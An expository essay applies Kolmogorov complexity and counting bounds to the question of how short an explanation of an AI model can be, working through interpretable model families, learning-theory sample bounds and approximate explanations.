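# How many functions fit in a description of k bits, and what that says about explaining complex models

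## Functions, programs and description length

There are few short descriptions, because a small number of bits can be arranged in only a few ways. There are far more functions, which are rules that assign an output to every possible input, so most functions have no short description. Some people argue that a complex AI model therefore has no simple explanation, since it is a function.

The arithmetic is undisputed, but people disagree about whether a result about most functions applies to a particular model. Engineers do not pick a trained neural network at random from all possible functions, and a customer who wants to know why a bank's model refused her a loan may have no use for a stand-in for the entire model. The disagreement has practical consequences for regulation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses similar reasoning to argue that no regulatory framework can combine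 unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Readers need a few definitions to judge such a claim, most of them decades older than the field of AI explanation.

### Models as functions

For counting, a model is a function f from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. This definition excludes weights, layers and training data, so two networks with quite different internals are the same function if they return the same output for every input.

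The smallest useful example has three binary inputs and a yes/no answer, like a hallway lamp with three switches. Each switch is up (1) or down (0), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings, and in each setting the lamp is on (1) or off (0). The function's truth table is the list of these eight answers in a fixed order. In ordinary hallway wiring, flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on, and the lamp is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. Mathematicians call this function parity. The table below compares it with a wiring that has no such simple rule.

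| Switches | Parity | Another wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The output column for parity, read downwards, is the string 01101001, and the column for the other wiring is 11010010. Every string of eight bits is the truth table of exactly one function, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions of three switches. With n binary inputs the table has N = 2^n rows, which is 1,048,576 rows for twenty inputs and about 10^236 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white.

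### Programs and K(f)

A function can be described by copying out its truth table, but some functions have a much shorter description. The instruction "start with 0, flip it at every 1 in the input, and report the result" computes parity on twenty inputs, and it works equally well for three inputs or 784. If someone instead fills in the twenty-input table by tossing a coin for each row, almost certainly nothing much shorter than the table will reproduce it. A program for that function has to contain about a million bits of table, plus a routine for looking up the right row.

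To measure this contrast, we have to define what counts as a description. A program is a string of bits, and a universal machine is an interpreter that can imitate any other computing machine when given the right program. For a fixed universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine return f(x) for every input x. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English reprint of a 1965 Russian paper, similarly defined the complexity of one object given another as the length of the shortest program that produces the first from the second. For a yes/no function of n inputs, K(f) is at most 2^n plus a constant, because a program can always consist of the function's table, which takes 2^n bits, and a look-up routine of fixed length.

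A universal machine can have a short description. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, built one that takes 236 bits to describe, compared with 5,495 for a universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose worked out in a popular book. Tromp's online notes, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, last revised in 2024, reduce the 236 bits to 232 and list some programs for the machine. One program of 55 bits prints 65,536 ones in a row, which is the truth table of the sixteen-input function that always returns yes. The common compression programs gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same output. Another program, of 167 bits, prints the endless sequence of yes/no answers to whether each whole number from 0 up is prime, so even an infinite table can have a very short description if a rule generates it.

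The measure is useless for a function as small as the hallway lamp's, because the table is only eight bits long and hardly any instruction for parity is shorter than that. Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100, and he intended his theorem for quantities so large that fixed overheads are negligible.

### What a change of machine costs

Those overheads come from the choice of machine. A function might have a 250-bit program on one universal machine and need a longer one on another, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. Suppose p is the shortest program for f on machine A. Because machine B is universal, it can run an interpreter for A, written as a string s in B's language. Running s followed by p on B computes f, so the shortest program for f on B is at most |s| bits longer than p, plus a few bits to mark where s stops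 and p starts. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two values of K(f) differ by at most a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on f.

Tromp calculated bounds on c for two minimal notations, lambda calculus and combinatory logic. Moving from combinatory logic to lambda calculus adds at most 130 bits, and moving back adds at most 617. His notes also contain an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. Kolmogorov guessed that complexities measured on "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, make a rougher estimate from programming experience. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests constants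 between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

The choice of machine matters less when the object being described is large. Kolmogorov's example was the text of *War and Peace*, for which a few hundred bits are negligible. They can matter for an explanation short enough for a person. Suppose the budget k, the maximum length of an explanation, is 300 bits. A function with a 250-bit program in combinatory logic fits. By the theorem, its shortest program in lambda calculus has at most 380 bits, so it may or may not fit there. For a function with a 250-bit program in lambda calculus, the upper bound in combinatory logic is 867 bits. Rao treats the choice of machine as a "constant factor" that becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. The theorem in fact gives an additive constant, which is negligible for a sufficiently complex model but may not be for its explanation, which is supposed to be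 simple.

Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the subject, raised a related worry, which Bauwens and colleagues quote. Many formulas have complexity in an exponent, where a tolerable constant would be tens of bits. This applies to counting arguments, because the number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit of budget, so a shift of 130 bits multiplies it by about 10^39.

For any model f, however large, one can even build a universal machine on which K(f) is 1. The new machine computes f when the program is the single bit 1, and otherwise expects a 0 followed by an ordinary program for an existing universal machine. This machine is still universal, and K rises by at most one bit for every other function compared with the existing machine. Theorists use similar constructions in proofs. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, builds a universal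 machine on which a special function handles programs that begin with 1 and a standard machine handles programs that begin with a fixed run of zeros. He uses it to show that a fast algorithm that can look up values of K still cannot decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. According to earlier work that he cites, such an algorithm can do this on some other universal machines.

The number of short programs is still limited on any machine, but the choice of machine determines which functions have short programs. A claim that a particular model cannot be described in a few hundred bits therefore means little without a specified machine or language.

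### K has no general algorithm

No program can compute K in general. A search that tries all programs in order of length and stops at the first that reproduces f can get stuck on a program that runs forever, and no procedure can identify all such programs in advance.

No program can compute K for every truth table, however clever its method. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could then search larger and larger truth tables until it found one whose K exceeds two million, and compute the function that table describes. That function would then have a program of little more than a million bits, even though the search chose it because it has no program of two million bits or fewer. This contradiction shows that the supposed program cannot exist. As Bauwens and colleagues point out, the proof also rules out computing K to within any fixed margin of error.

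Any program that computes f shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, and a shorter program improves this upper bound. Lower bounds for a particular function are harder to prove, but showing that a particular model has no short explanation requires one.

### From circuits to explanations

The counting idea is older than K. Claude Shannon used it at Bell Labs in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) to show that most functions need large switching circuits, because there are too few small ones to compute them all. Umans's lecture slides, *Circuit Lower Bounds*, give the modern version, in which almost every yes/no function of n inputs requires a circuit with on the order of 2^n/n gates. In the 1960s three people replaced circuits with programs, more or less independently. Ray Solomonoff was first, in reports from the start of the decade and a 1964 paper, while looking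 for a general theory of prediction from data. Kolmogorov followed in 1965 with a definition of information. Gregory Chaitin began by measuring the size of Turing machines and, in his second paper, constructed a machine that is optimal up to a constant. The application to explaining AI is recent. Besides Rao's paper, one example is *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), which uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a model's individual outputs to bound the length of the explanations that accompany them.

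Rao's definitions are the ones to keep in mind, since they put the argument in its plainest form. An AI system is a function f. An explanation of f is another function g, with the same inputs and outputs, that approximates f and that humans can interpret "according to some criterion". For the criterion Rao turns to description length. The interpretability class I_k is the set of all functions g with K(g) at most k:

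I_k = { g : K(g) ≤ k }.

The classes are nested, so raising the limit from 100 bits to 200 can only add functions. I_k contains at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions, because that is the number of programs with k bits or fewer.

These definitions make an explanation the same kind of object as the model, something that returns an output for every input. A sentence about why one applicant was refused, or a photograph with the decisive region marked, does not qualify as an explanation as it stands.

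The other choice is to use a number of bits as a proxy for intelligibility. Rao describes K(g) as the "minimal cognitive resources" needed to understand g, but this is an assumption that no theorem supports. Tromp's 167-bit program for the primes is well inside I_200, yet very few people could tell what it computes by looking at it. The sentence "n is above 1 and has no divisor but 1 and n" takes 344 bits at eight bits a character, and a schoolchild can follow it, though only because she already knows what a divisor is. K also ignores running time. Kolmogorov listed it as a disadvantage of his definition that an object may have a very short program that would take absurdly long to run. Such a function belongs to I_k for a small k, but a person who had the program still could not use it to predict a single output.

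## Count the functions that fit in k bits

The interpretability class I_k, for a budget of k bits, has at most 2^(k+1) − 1 members. The proof takes a few lines and uses no facts about AI, people or explanations. Rao counts the available programs, then matches functions to them.

Of the bit strings that can serve as programs, there is one of length 0, the empty one, and there are two of length 1 and four of length 2. Each extra bit doubles the number, so there are 2^i strings of length i. The total up to length k is

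S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k.

Doubling every term gives 2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2^k + 2^(k+1). Subtracting S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k cancels everything except 2^(k+1) and the 1, which leaves S = 2^(k+1) − 1. For k = 2, the seven strings are the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11.

By definition, every function g in I_k has at least one program of k bits or fewer. We assign g its shortest program, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Two different functions never receive the same program, because a program run on a fixed machine returns only one output for each input. I_k therefore cannot have more members than there are strings of k bits or fewer.

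The argument works for any machine or language, even if the machine has extra information. Gács, in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), states that for any string y the machine receives alongside the program, fewer than 2^(u+1) objects have a description of u bits or fewer. If y is a textbook on credit risk, some functions that a bank cares about may have much shorter descriptions, but the limit on how many functions can have short descriptions stays the same.

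### How close the bound comes

I_k is smaller than the cap. Many strings duplicate one another. For example, adding a do-nothing instruction to the parity program gives a second program for parity. Other strings run forever on some input, or halt with an output that is neither yes nor no. Choosing a better machine cannot remove all the programs that never halt. Shen (2015) points out in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that any machine good enough to define the measure must fail to produce an output for some programs, since otherwise complexity would be computable.

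For the same reason, no algorithm can compute the exact size of I_k for every k and every number of inputs. If one could, we could run all programs of up to k bits in parallel until that many different functions had appeared. The programs still running could not produce a new function, so we could compute K, which is impossible.

The cap is nevertheless the right size up to a constant factor. To see this, write a short header, c bits long, which tells the machine to treat the rest of the program as the first rows of a truth table, fill the remaining rows with zeros, and look up the answer. For the hallway lamp with three switches, the header followed by 011 gives the table 01100000, so the lamp is on at settings 001 and 010 only. A budget of k bits leaves k − c bits after the header. These can take 2^(k−c) values, and each gives a different function as long as the table has at least k − c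 rows. So

2^(k−c) ≤ |I_k| ≤ 2^(k+1) − 1.

Shen proves the corresponding result for strings. The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of about 2^(c+1), where c is the length of the header in bits. This factor does not depend on k, but it can be enormous. With a 100-bit header, it is about 2.5 × 10^30. Measured in bits, the gap is only 101, which is negligible when k is a million but about a third of k when k is 300.

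Many theorists prefer machines on which no program is the beginning of another. Such programs, which they call prefix-free, show by their own content where they end. The cap then falls to 2^k, by a result known as Kraft's inequality. Toss a coin repeatedly and write the results down as bits. The chance that the sequence begins with a particular program p of length |p| is 2^(−|p|). At most one program can match the start of the sequence, because if two did, the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The chances therefore add up to no more than 1:

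Σ 2^(−|p|) ≤ 1.

If M programs have length k or less, each contributes at least 2^(−k) to this sum, so M × 2^(−k) ≤ 1 and M ≤ 2^k. For k = 2, the set {00, 01, 10, 11} has the maximum of four programs, while {0, 10, 11} has only three because the one-bit program takes up half of the available probability.

Requiring programs to be prefix-free halves the cap but can make them longer, because a program that contains a literal table must also state the table's length. Shen describes a simple way to do this: write the length in binary, double every bit, and add 01 as an end mark. This adds 42 bits for a table of a million bits. The second part of *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the general result. Ordinary complexity never exceeds a string's length n by more than a constant, but for every n, some strings of length n have a prefix-free complexity of n plus the complexity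 of n, up to a constant. The rest of the counting here uses ordinary programs and the cap of 2^(k+1) − 1.

### The share of functions with a short program

With N = 2^n rows in the truth table, there are 2^N, or 2^(2^n), yes/no functions of n inputs. Suppose we want a program at least c bits shorter than the table. The budget is k = N − c, and the share of functions that can meet it is less than

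2^(N−c+1) / 2^N = 2^(1−c).

Fewer than 1 function in 512 therefore has a program at least 10 bits shorter than its truth table, and fewer than 1 in 524,288 has one at least 20 bits shorter. These bounds hold for any number of inputs. For twenty inputs, the truth table has 1,048,576 bits, and the share of functions with a program at most half that long is below 2^(−524,287).

The first part of *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* shows that at least 2^n − 2^(n−c) + 1 of the 2^n strings of length n cannot be shortened by more than c bits. In a footnote, Shen applies similar counting to an imaginary company whose software supposedly compresses every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less. There are 2^1000 files of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^901 files of 900 bits or less. The software would therefore have to turn different originals into the same compressed file, and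 no one could then recover them all.

Raising k by one doubles the maximum number of functions that fit (and adds one), but adding one input squares the number of possible functions, because it doubles the length of the truth table. There are 256 functions with three inputs, 65,536 with four and about 4.3 billion with five. To keep pace, k would have to double with every new input.

A loan form with eight yes/no questions allows 2^256 possible rules for granting a loan. There are at most about 2^301 programs of 300 bits or fewer, so counting alone doesn't rule out a program that short for every rule. Each additional question squares the number of rules. With nine questions there are 2^512, and at most one in 2^211 of them, or roughly one in 10^63, has a program of 300 bits or fewer.

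### The bound applies equally to obscure functions

Someone could fill in 2^(k+1) − 1 truth tables by tossing coins and declare that only the functions in this catalogue may serve as explanations. The catalogue would have as many members as I_k could possibly have, so it would cover just as small a share of all functions, and any theorem that relies only on the size of I_k would hold for it too. Yet nobody could learn anything about a model by reading one of these tables. The only requirement is that the compiler fixes the catalogue before seeing the model, since otherwise they could include the model itself.

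Most coin-toss tables have long programs and so do not belong to I_k, but a short program can list tables that look patternless. Shen proves that if an algorithm can list the members of a family of sets, and the n-th set has at most 2^n members, then every member of the n-th set has complexity at most n + c for some constant c. The listed tables therefore fit within a slightly larger budget, and they are no easier to read than coin-toss tables.

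Shen also shows that three properties determine Kolmogorov complexity up to an additive constant. First, applying a fixed computable transformation to an object raises its complexity by at most a constant. Second, an algorithm can approach the value from above. Third, the number of objects with complexity below n lies between two fixed multiples of 2^n, which is the count this section describes. None of these properties concerns whether a person can follow the description, so the link to human understanding remains a separate assumption.

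### Counting the families that people use

Designers of interpretable models usually search for a good model within a family, such as decision trees, rather than among all programs. If a family has M members, we can number them and write each number in about log2 M bits. By the same counting bound, no scheme can describe most of the members in far fewer bits.

A decision tree asks about one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) notes that, when features are binary, the number of trees depends on the shape, which the Catalan numbers count, and on the labels. With s splits there are Catalan(s) = (2s)! / (s!(s+1)!) shapes. Each split tests one of n features, which gives n^s choices, and each of the s + 1 leaves holds a yes or a no, which gives 2^(s+1).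 The number of trees is therefore

Catalan(s) × n^s × 2^(s+1).

With seven splits and twenty features, the number of possible trees is 429 × 20^7 × 2^8, or about 1.4 × 10^14, which is almost exactly 2^47. An eighth split adds about 7 bits: 4.3 to name the feature, 1 to label the extra leaf, and the rest to describe the tree's shape.

This is again an upper bound on the number of functions, because different trees can compute the same function. With one split and twenty features, the formula gives 80 trees. In 40 of them, both leaves hold the same verdict, so these trees compute only two functions, always yes and always no. The other 40 each compute a different function, for a total of 42. Because splits can be redundant, the count for seven splits already includes every function that a smaller tree can compute.

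A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader goes down the list and takes the answer from the first condition that holds, or a default answer if none does. Kearns and Vazirani define rule lists formally in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, where each condition is a conjunction, which requires several features to all have stated values. With n features available and ℓ used per condition, there are at most (2n)^ℓ conditions, because each part specifies a feature and whether it must be present or absent. There are then at most 2 × (2 × (2n)^ℓ)^r lists of r rules. Three rules with two features each, chosen from twenty, give about 2^36 lists, and each further rule adds nearly 12 bits. A single conjunction of any length takes fewer bits than this three-rule list. Each feature is required, forbidden or ignored, so there are at most 3^n conjunctions, or about 2^32 for twenty features.

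Formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" can be shorter still. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) measures a formula's size as the number of feature occurrences plus the number of connectives. For a German credit data set, a formula of size 6 predicts a loan unless the applicant has both a negative account balance and an above-median loan duration, with an exception for people employed at managerial level. Its predictions disagreed with the data in 27% of cases. Formulas for data sets on breast cancer and radar signals had sizes 8 and 7.

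To count such formulas, let F(s) be the number of size s. There are n formulas of size 1. A larger formula is either the negation of one that is one symbol shorter, or an "and" or "or" of two formulas whose sizes add up to s − 1:

F(s) = F(s−1) + 2 × [F(1)F(s−2) + F(2)F(s−3) + … + F(s−2)F(1)].

With twenty features, F(6) is 328,020, or about 18 bits, and F(8) is about 47 million, or 25 bits. In the long run, each further symbol adds just under 4 bits.

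Circuits are the most flexible of these families, because one part of a circuit can feed several others. In a circuit of G gates with two inputs each, every gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits and takes its inputs from at most n + G wires, so there are at most (16(n+G)^2)^G circuits. Ten gates on twenty inputs make about 2^138. Shannon showed that most functions need about 2^n/n gates by comparing a count like this with the number of functions. For twenty inputs, 30,000 gates allow about 2^1,012,000 circuits. That is a tiny share of the 2^1,048,576 functions, so almost every function of twenty inputs needs more than 30,000 gates. This count treats circuits as different even when only the numbering of their gates differs, and correcting for that raises the lower bound towards 2^20/20, or about 52,000 gates.

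### Linear threshold functions

The scoring rule is probably the most familiar interpretable model. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and returns yes if the total passes a threshold. On binary inputs, mathematicians call the resulting function a linear threshold function. These functions are harder to count because the weights can be any real numbers and many choices of weights give the same function.

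The standard method is geometric. The n weights and the threshold together are a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each of the 2^n inputs divides that space into two halves, one where the weights give a yes on that input and one where they give a no. Moving the point without crossing any of these boundaries leaves every answer unchanged. The number of functions therefore equals the number of regions into which 2^n boundaries cut the space, and several people showed in the early 1960s that this is at most

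2 × [C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two inputs the bound is 14, which is exact, since of the 16 functions only parity and its opposite are impossible for a scoring rule.

Showing that the true number comes close to this bound took much longer. Baldi and Vershynin, in *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018), quote a result that puts the base-2 logarithm of the number between (1 − 10/log n) × n^2 and n^2. With natural logarithms, the lower end is below zero until n passes about 22,000. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, settled the matter by proving that the number is 2 × C(2^n − 1, n), with a relative error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The paper also links to a transcript in which a large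 language model proves a weaker form of the result. In bits, Xie's formula is

n^2 − log2(n!) + 1,

or about 340 bits for twenty features and 9,476 for a hundred.

The table below collects the counts for twenty yes/no features.

| Family | Bits to name a member | Bits added by one more part |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas of 6 symbols | 18 | about 4 per symbol |
| Conjunctions of any length | 32 | 1.6 per feature |
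| Rule lists, 3 rules of 2 conditions | 36 | about 12 per rule |
| Decision trees, 7 splits | 47 | about 7 per split |
| Circuits, 10 gates | 138 | about 15 per gate |
| Linear threshold functions, any weights | 340 | about 37 per feature |
| All functions | 1,048,576 | doubles with each feature |

Even the threshold functions are a negligible share of all functions. A scoring rule can compute more functions if its score includes products of features, and it can compute any yes/no function if those products can include enough features. But Baldi and Vershynin cite a proof by Alon that most functions of n features need products of at least n/2 features. With twenty features, that means products of at least ten, and a score that allows products of up to ten has 616,666 possible terms, counting the constant.

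The order of the families in the table is a poor guide to how easy they are to use. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares families by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a given model. One question is whether a small set of an applicant's features is enough to settle the decision, whatever the other features are. A fast algorithm answers this for scoring rules, but for decision trees the problem is NP-complete, which almost certainly rules out a fast general method. Counting how many ways of filling in missing features would lead to a yes is easy for trees but hard for scoring rules. The paper does not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, but its results show that the better family depends on the question.

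### Rao's estimates for common models

These counts provide a check on Rao's Proposition 3.7, which estimates K for several kinds of model. For linear models with n features, the estimate is O(n log n), meaning at most a constant multiple of n log n for large n. In the proof sketch, the n coefficients and the intercept each have O(log n) bits of precision.

Xie's count shows that this cannot hold for linear models in general. By the counting bound, fewer than 1 in 512 threshold functions has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the base-2 logarithm of their number. Most therefore need close to n^2 − log2(n!) bits, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of n log n. With n = 100 features, giving each coefficient and the intercept log2(100) bits takes 671 bits. Four times that precision takes 2,684 bits, but a typical threshold function needs about 9,476, or 94 for each coefficient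 and the intercept. With real-valued inputs, most linear functions have no program of any length, because there are uncountably many possible slopes and only countably many programs.

The estimate is correct if the modeller rounds each weight to about log n bits, which may be sensible when a person has to read the model. For example, a bank could use a scorecard with twenty features whose weights and threshold are all whole numbers from −10 to 10. Specifying such a scorecard takes about 92 bits, far fewer than the 340 for an arbitrary threshold function. But the estimate then applies only to scorecards, and a linear model trained with ordinary numerical precision may have no exact equivalent among them. Rao's estimate for neural networks avoids this problem by including the precision of the weights as a separate quantity, and the entry for linear models should do the same.

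For a decision tree with |T| nodes, Rao gives an estimate of O(|T| log |T|) bits, which allows O(log |T|) bits for each split condition. But each split has to name one of n features, which takes log n bits. A tree with one split has three nodes whether it chooses among twenty features or a million, so Rao's estimate stays the same while the number of bits needed to name the feature rises from about 4 to 20. The estimate is safe only when the tree is large enough relative to the number of features. For s splits and at least two features, the count above suggests a constant multiple of s log n instead. The estimate for rule lists needs the same correction.

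The counting bound holds despite both errors. They matter when someone uses the estimates to decide which models fit in a given number of bits, because a full-precision linear model can require many times more bits than Rao's expression gives.

### Larger classes and longer definitions

*A monotone connection between model class size and description length* (Jaakkola, Kuusisto and Vilander, 2023) presents a similar-sounding result in logic, but about a different kind of class. A "model" in this paper is a collection of a fixed number of objects, each of which has or lacks certain properties. The paper's logical language can express how many objects are of a given type, but only up to a threshold d. Models that satisfy the same formulas form a class, and the description length of the class is the size of the shortest formula that defines it.

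For instance, with one property and a threshold of 1, a formula of size 2 defines the class that contains only the collection in which every object has the property. The class of collections in which some objects have the property and some lack it is larger, containing all but two collections, and its shortest formula is also longer, with size 5.

Jaakkola, Kuusisto and Vilander prove that this holds much more widely. Two classes are comparable if each type of object is at least as frequent in the second as in the first, counting only up to d, and the total difference exceeds a fixed constant. When the number of objects is large relative to d and to the number of properties, the second of two comparable classes is larger and its shortest formula is longer. The theorem does not order classes that are not comparable.

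In this theorem one formula describes a whole class of collections, whereas in the counting bound each function in a class needs its own description. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that a larger family of explanations has longer members, which follows from counting strings. The two results agree about typical objects. A collection drawn at random is more likely to fall in a large class than in a small one, and among comparable classes the large ones take longer to define. Similarly, a function drawn at random almost always needs a long program.

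### The same count in learning theory

Long before anyone applied the size of a class to explanations, learning theorists used it to study when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with any sequence of observations is also a learning algorithm under Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a rule with low error.

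The proof for a finite class H is short, and Kearns and Vazirani set it out. Someone draws m examples independently from a fixed distribution, and the true function labels them. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share ε of new examples from the same distribution. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules. The chance that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most

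|H| × (1 − ε)^m.

If this is no more than δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H that fits all the examples has error of at most ε. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 2^47 decision trees with seven splits on twenty features, ln |H| is about 32.6. With an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the sum divided by 0.05 gives 712 examples. Using the exact value of ln(1 − ε) instead of the approximation reduces this to 694. Each additional bit in the size of the class adds about 14 examples, so each further split adds about 100. Conjunctions require only 500 examples, while threshold functions with unrestricted weights require nearly 4,800. For the class of all functions, the formula gives 14.5 million examples, about fourteen times the number of possible inputs, so the guarantee is useless.

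Kearns and Vazirani treat the size of the class and the length of the rule as equivalent measures of simplicity, since a typical member of a small class has a short description. They also describe learning as compression, in which a short rule reproduces m labels using fewer than m bits. A learner that stores the examples in a table uses n + 1 bits for each and has no basis for predicting the next one. In their general theorem, the length of the rule may grow with the number of examples, as long as it grows more slowly than m raised to a fixed power below 1. As that power approaches 1, the number of examples required tends to infinity.

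The converse is also partly true. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) recounts that Board and Pitt proved it in 1990 for classes that allow exception lists. If such a class is learnable in Valiant's sense, it is also learnable by finding short rules. A class allows exception lists if one can change a rule's answers on a finite list of inputs and still have a rule in the class. In Board and Pitt's proof, the length of the rule depended on the required confidence, and Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence.

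Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues limited the length of their formulas because longer ones began to fit chance patterns in the training data. They calculated that with three features, which allow only the 256 functions in the hallway lamp example, a sample of 1,000 is enough to keep the expected gap between the lowest possible error on the sample and the lowest possible error on the whole population below 0.045.

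The bound for a finite class also works when the labels come from an AI model. An auditor could draw 712 applicants at random, record the bank model's decision on each, and look for a tree with seven splits that reproduces all of them. If such a tree exists, the auditor can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the model on at most 5% of applicants from the same population. The proof holds however complex the model is, though there may be no tree that fits a very complex model's decisions. The rules do not have to be trees. A coin-toss table that matched all 712 decisions would carry the same guarantee, provided it came from a catalogue of 2^47 tables that was fixed before the auditor drew the sample.

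## Allow the explanation some error

So far, a function has counted as fitting in k bits only if a program that short reproduced all of its outputs. People rarely expect an explanation to be that accurate. Rao requires g only to approximate f, and a loan officer might accept a rule that agrees with the bank's model on 95% of possible applications. A program that may be wrong on some inputs can approximate many functions instead of matching just one, so it takes fewer programs to cover every function.

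Allowing a small error can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a model takes twenty yes/no inputs and answers yes on a randomly chosen 1% of the possible input combinations and no on the rest. For almost any such choice, an exact description takes about 85,000 bits, nearly all of them used to list the exceptions. The rule "always no" takes only a few bits and is wrong on 1% of the combinations. Similarly, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* shows that tiny differences in a model's environment can make the environment's Kolmogorov complexity arbitrarily large while the gap in performance stays small. The paper therefore bases its bound on the complexity of individual outputs instead.

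### What one explanation covers

For yes/no functions, the error δ is the share of the N possible inputs on which f and g disagree. Every input counts equally here, including those that never occur in practice. An explanation g covers f if their truth tables differ in at most δN rows. To count the functions that g covers, we choose which rows of its table to change. There are C(N, i) ways to change exactly i rows, so the total is

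V = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, δN).

A good approximation uses the binary entropy of δ, which is the average information, in bits, from one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability δ:

H(δ) = δ log2(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log2(1/(1 − δ)).

H is 0 when δ is 0, about 0.81 when δ is 1/4, and 1 when δ is 1/2. For δ up to 1/2, V is at most 2^(H(δ)N). If we toss this coin once for each row and change the rows where it lands heads, a particular set of i rows, with i at most δN, comes up with probability δ^i × (1 − δ)^(N−i), which is at least 2^(−H(δ)N). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(H(δ)N) such sets. Vereshchagin and Vitányi state in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that V is smaller than this bound by at most a factor of order √N.

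A covering is a set of functions such that every function in a class lies within error δ of one of them. M explanations cover at most M × V functions, and there are 2^N yes/no functions in all, so a covering of all of them has at least

2^N / V ≥ 2^((1−H(δ))N)

members. Coding theorists call this the sphere-covering bound. By the counting bound, a budget that gives every function an explanation with error δ must therefore be at least about (1 − H(δ))N bits.

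### Five inputs in full

With five inputs the truth table has N = 32 rows, and an error of 1/4 allows 8 wrong rows. One explanation then covers

1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 + 201,376 + 906,192 + 3,365,856 + 10,518,300 = 15,033,173

functions. There are 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 functions of five inputs, and dividing by 15,033,173 gives 285.7, so a covering needs at least 286 members. A budget of 7 bits allows at most 255 programs and a budget of 8 bits allows 511. Counting therefore rules out only budgets below 8 bits. If the explanations had to match exactly, the budget would have to be 32 bits, because 31 bits allow 2^32 − 1 programs, one too few.

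The approximate formula gives (1 − 0.811) × 32, or about 6 bits. This is 2 bits too low because 2^(H(δ)N) overstates V, and the error matters for a table this small.

A set of 286 explanations may not be enough, because it would have to cover the functions with almost no overlap. An easy method that certainly works takes 17 bits. It uses 16 bits to copy out 16 rows of the table and one more to record whether yes or no is more common in the other 16. Giving that answer for all of the other 16 rows is wrong on at most 8 of them.

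Another method starts a list with any table and keeps adding tables that differ from every entry in more than 8 rows. When no more tables qualify, every function is within 8 rows of some entry, so the list is a covering. Any two entries differ in at least 9 rows, so no table can be within 4 rows of both. Each entry has 41,449 tables within 4 rows of it, which limits the list to 103,620 entries, fewer than the 131,072 combinations of 17 bits. Cohen and Vardy (2005), in *Duality between Packings and Coverings of the Hamming Space*, prove that every list that cannot be extended this way is well spread out, a covering with few entries, or both, by a standard they define.

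Choosing the list at random does much better. If we fill in M tables by tossing coins, the probability that none of them covers a given function is (1 − V/2^N)^M, so the expected number of uncovered functions is 2^N times that. Once M reaches about N × ln 2 × 2^N / V, this expected number is below 1, so at least one set of M tables covers every function. Cohen and Vardy attribute a bound of this size to Delsarte and Piret. For 32 rows and 8 errors, it gives a list of at most 6,337 functions, so 13 bits are enough to name an entry.

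### Larger tables

With ten inputs, N is 1,024, and the formula gives the following figures.

| Error (share of inputs) | Functions covered by one explanation, as a power of 2: H(δ)N | Bits needed to cover all functions: (1 − H(δ))N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 83 | 941 |
| 5% | 293 | 731 |
| 10% | 480 | 544 |
| 25% | 831 | 193 |
| 40% | 994 | 30 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 0 |

The first few errors save the most bits. An error of 1% allows only ten wrong rows but saves 83 bits, because the explanation can be wrong on whichever ten rows are hardest to describe. At 50%, one bit is enough, since either "always yes" or "always no" is right on at least half of the inputs.

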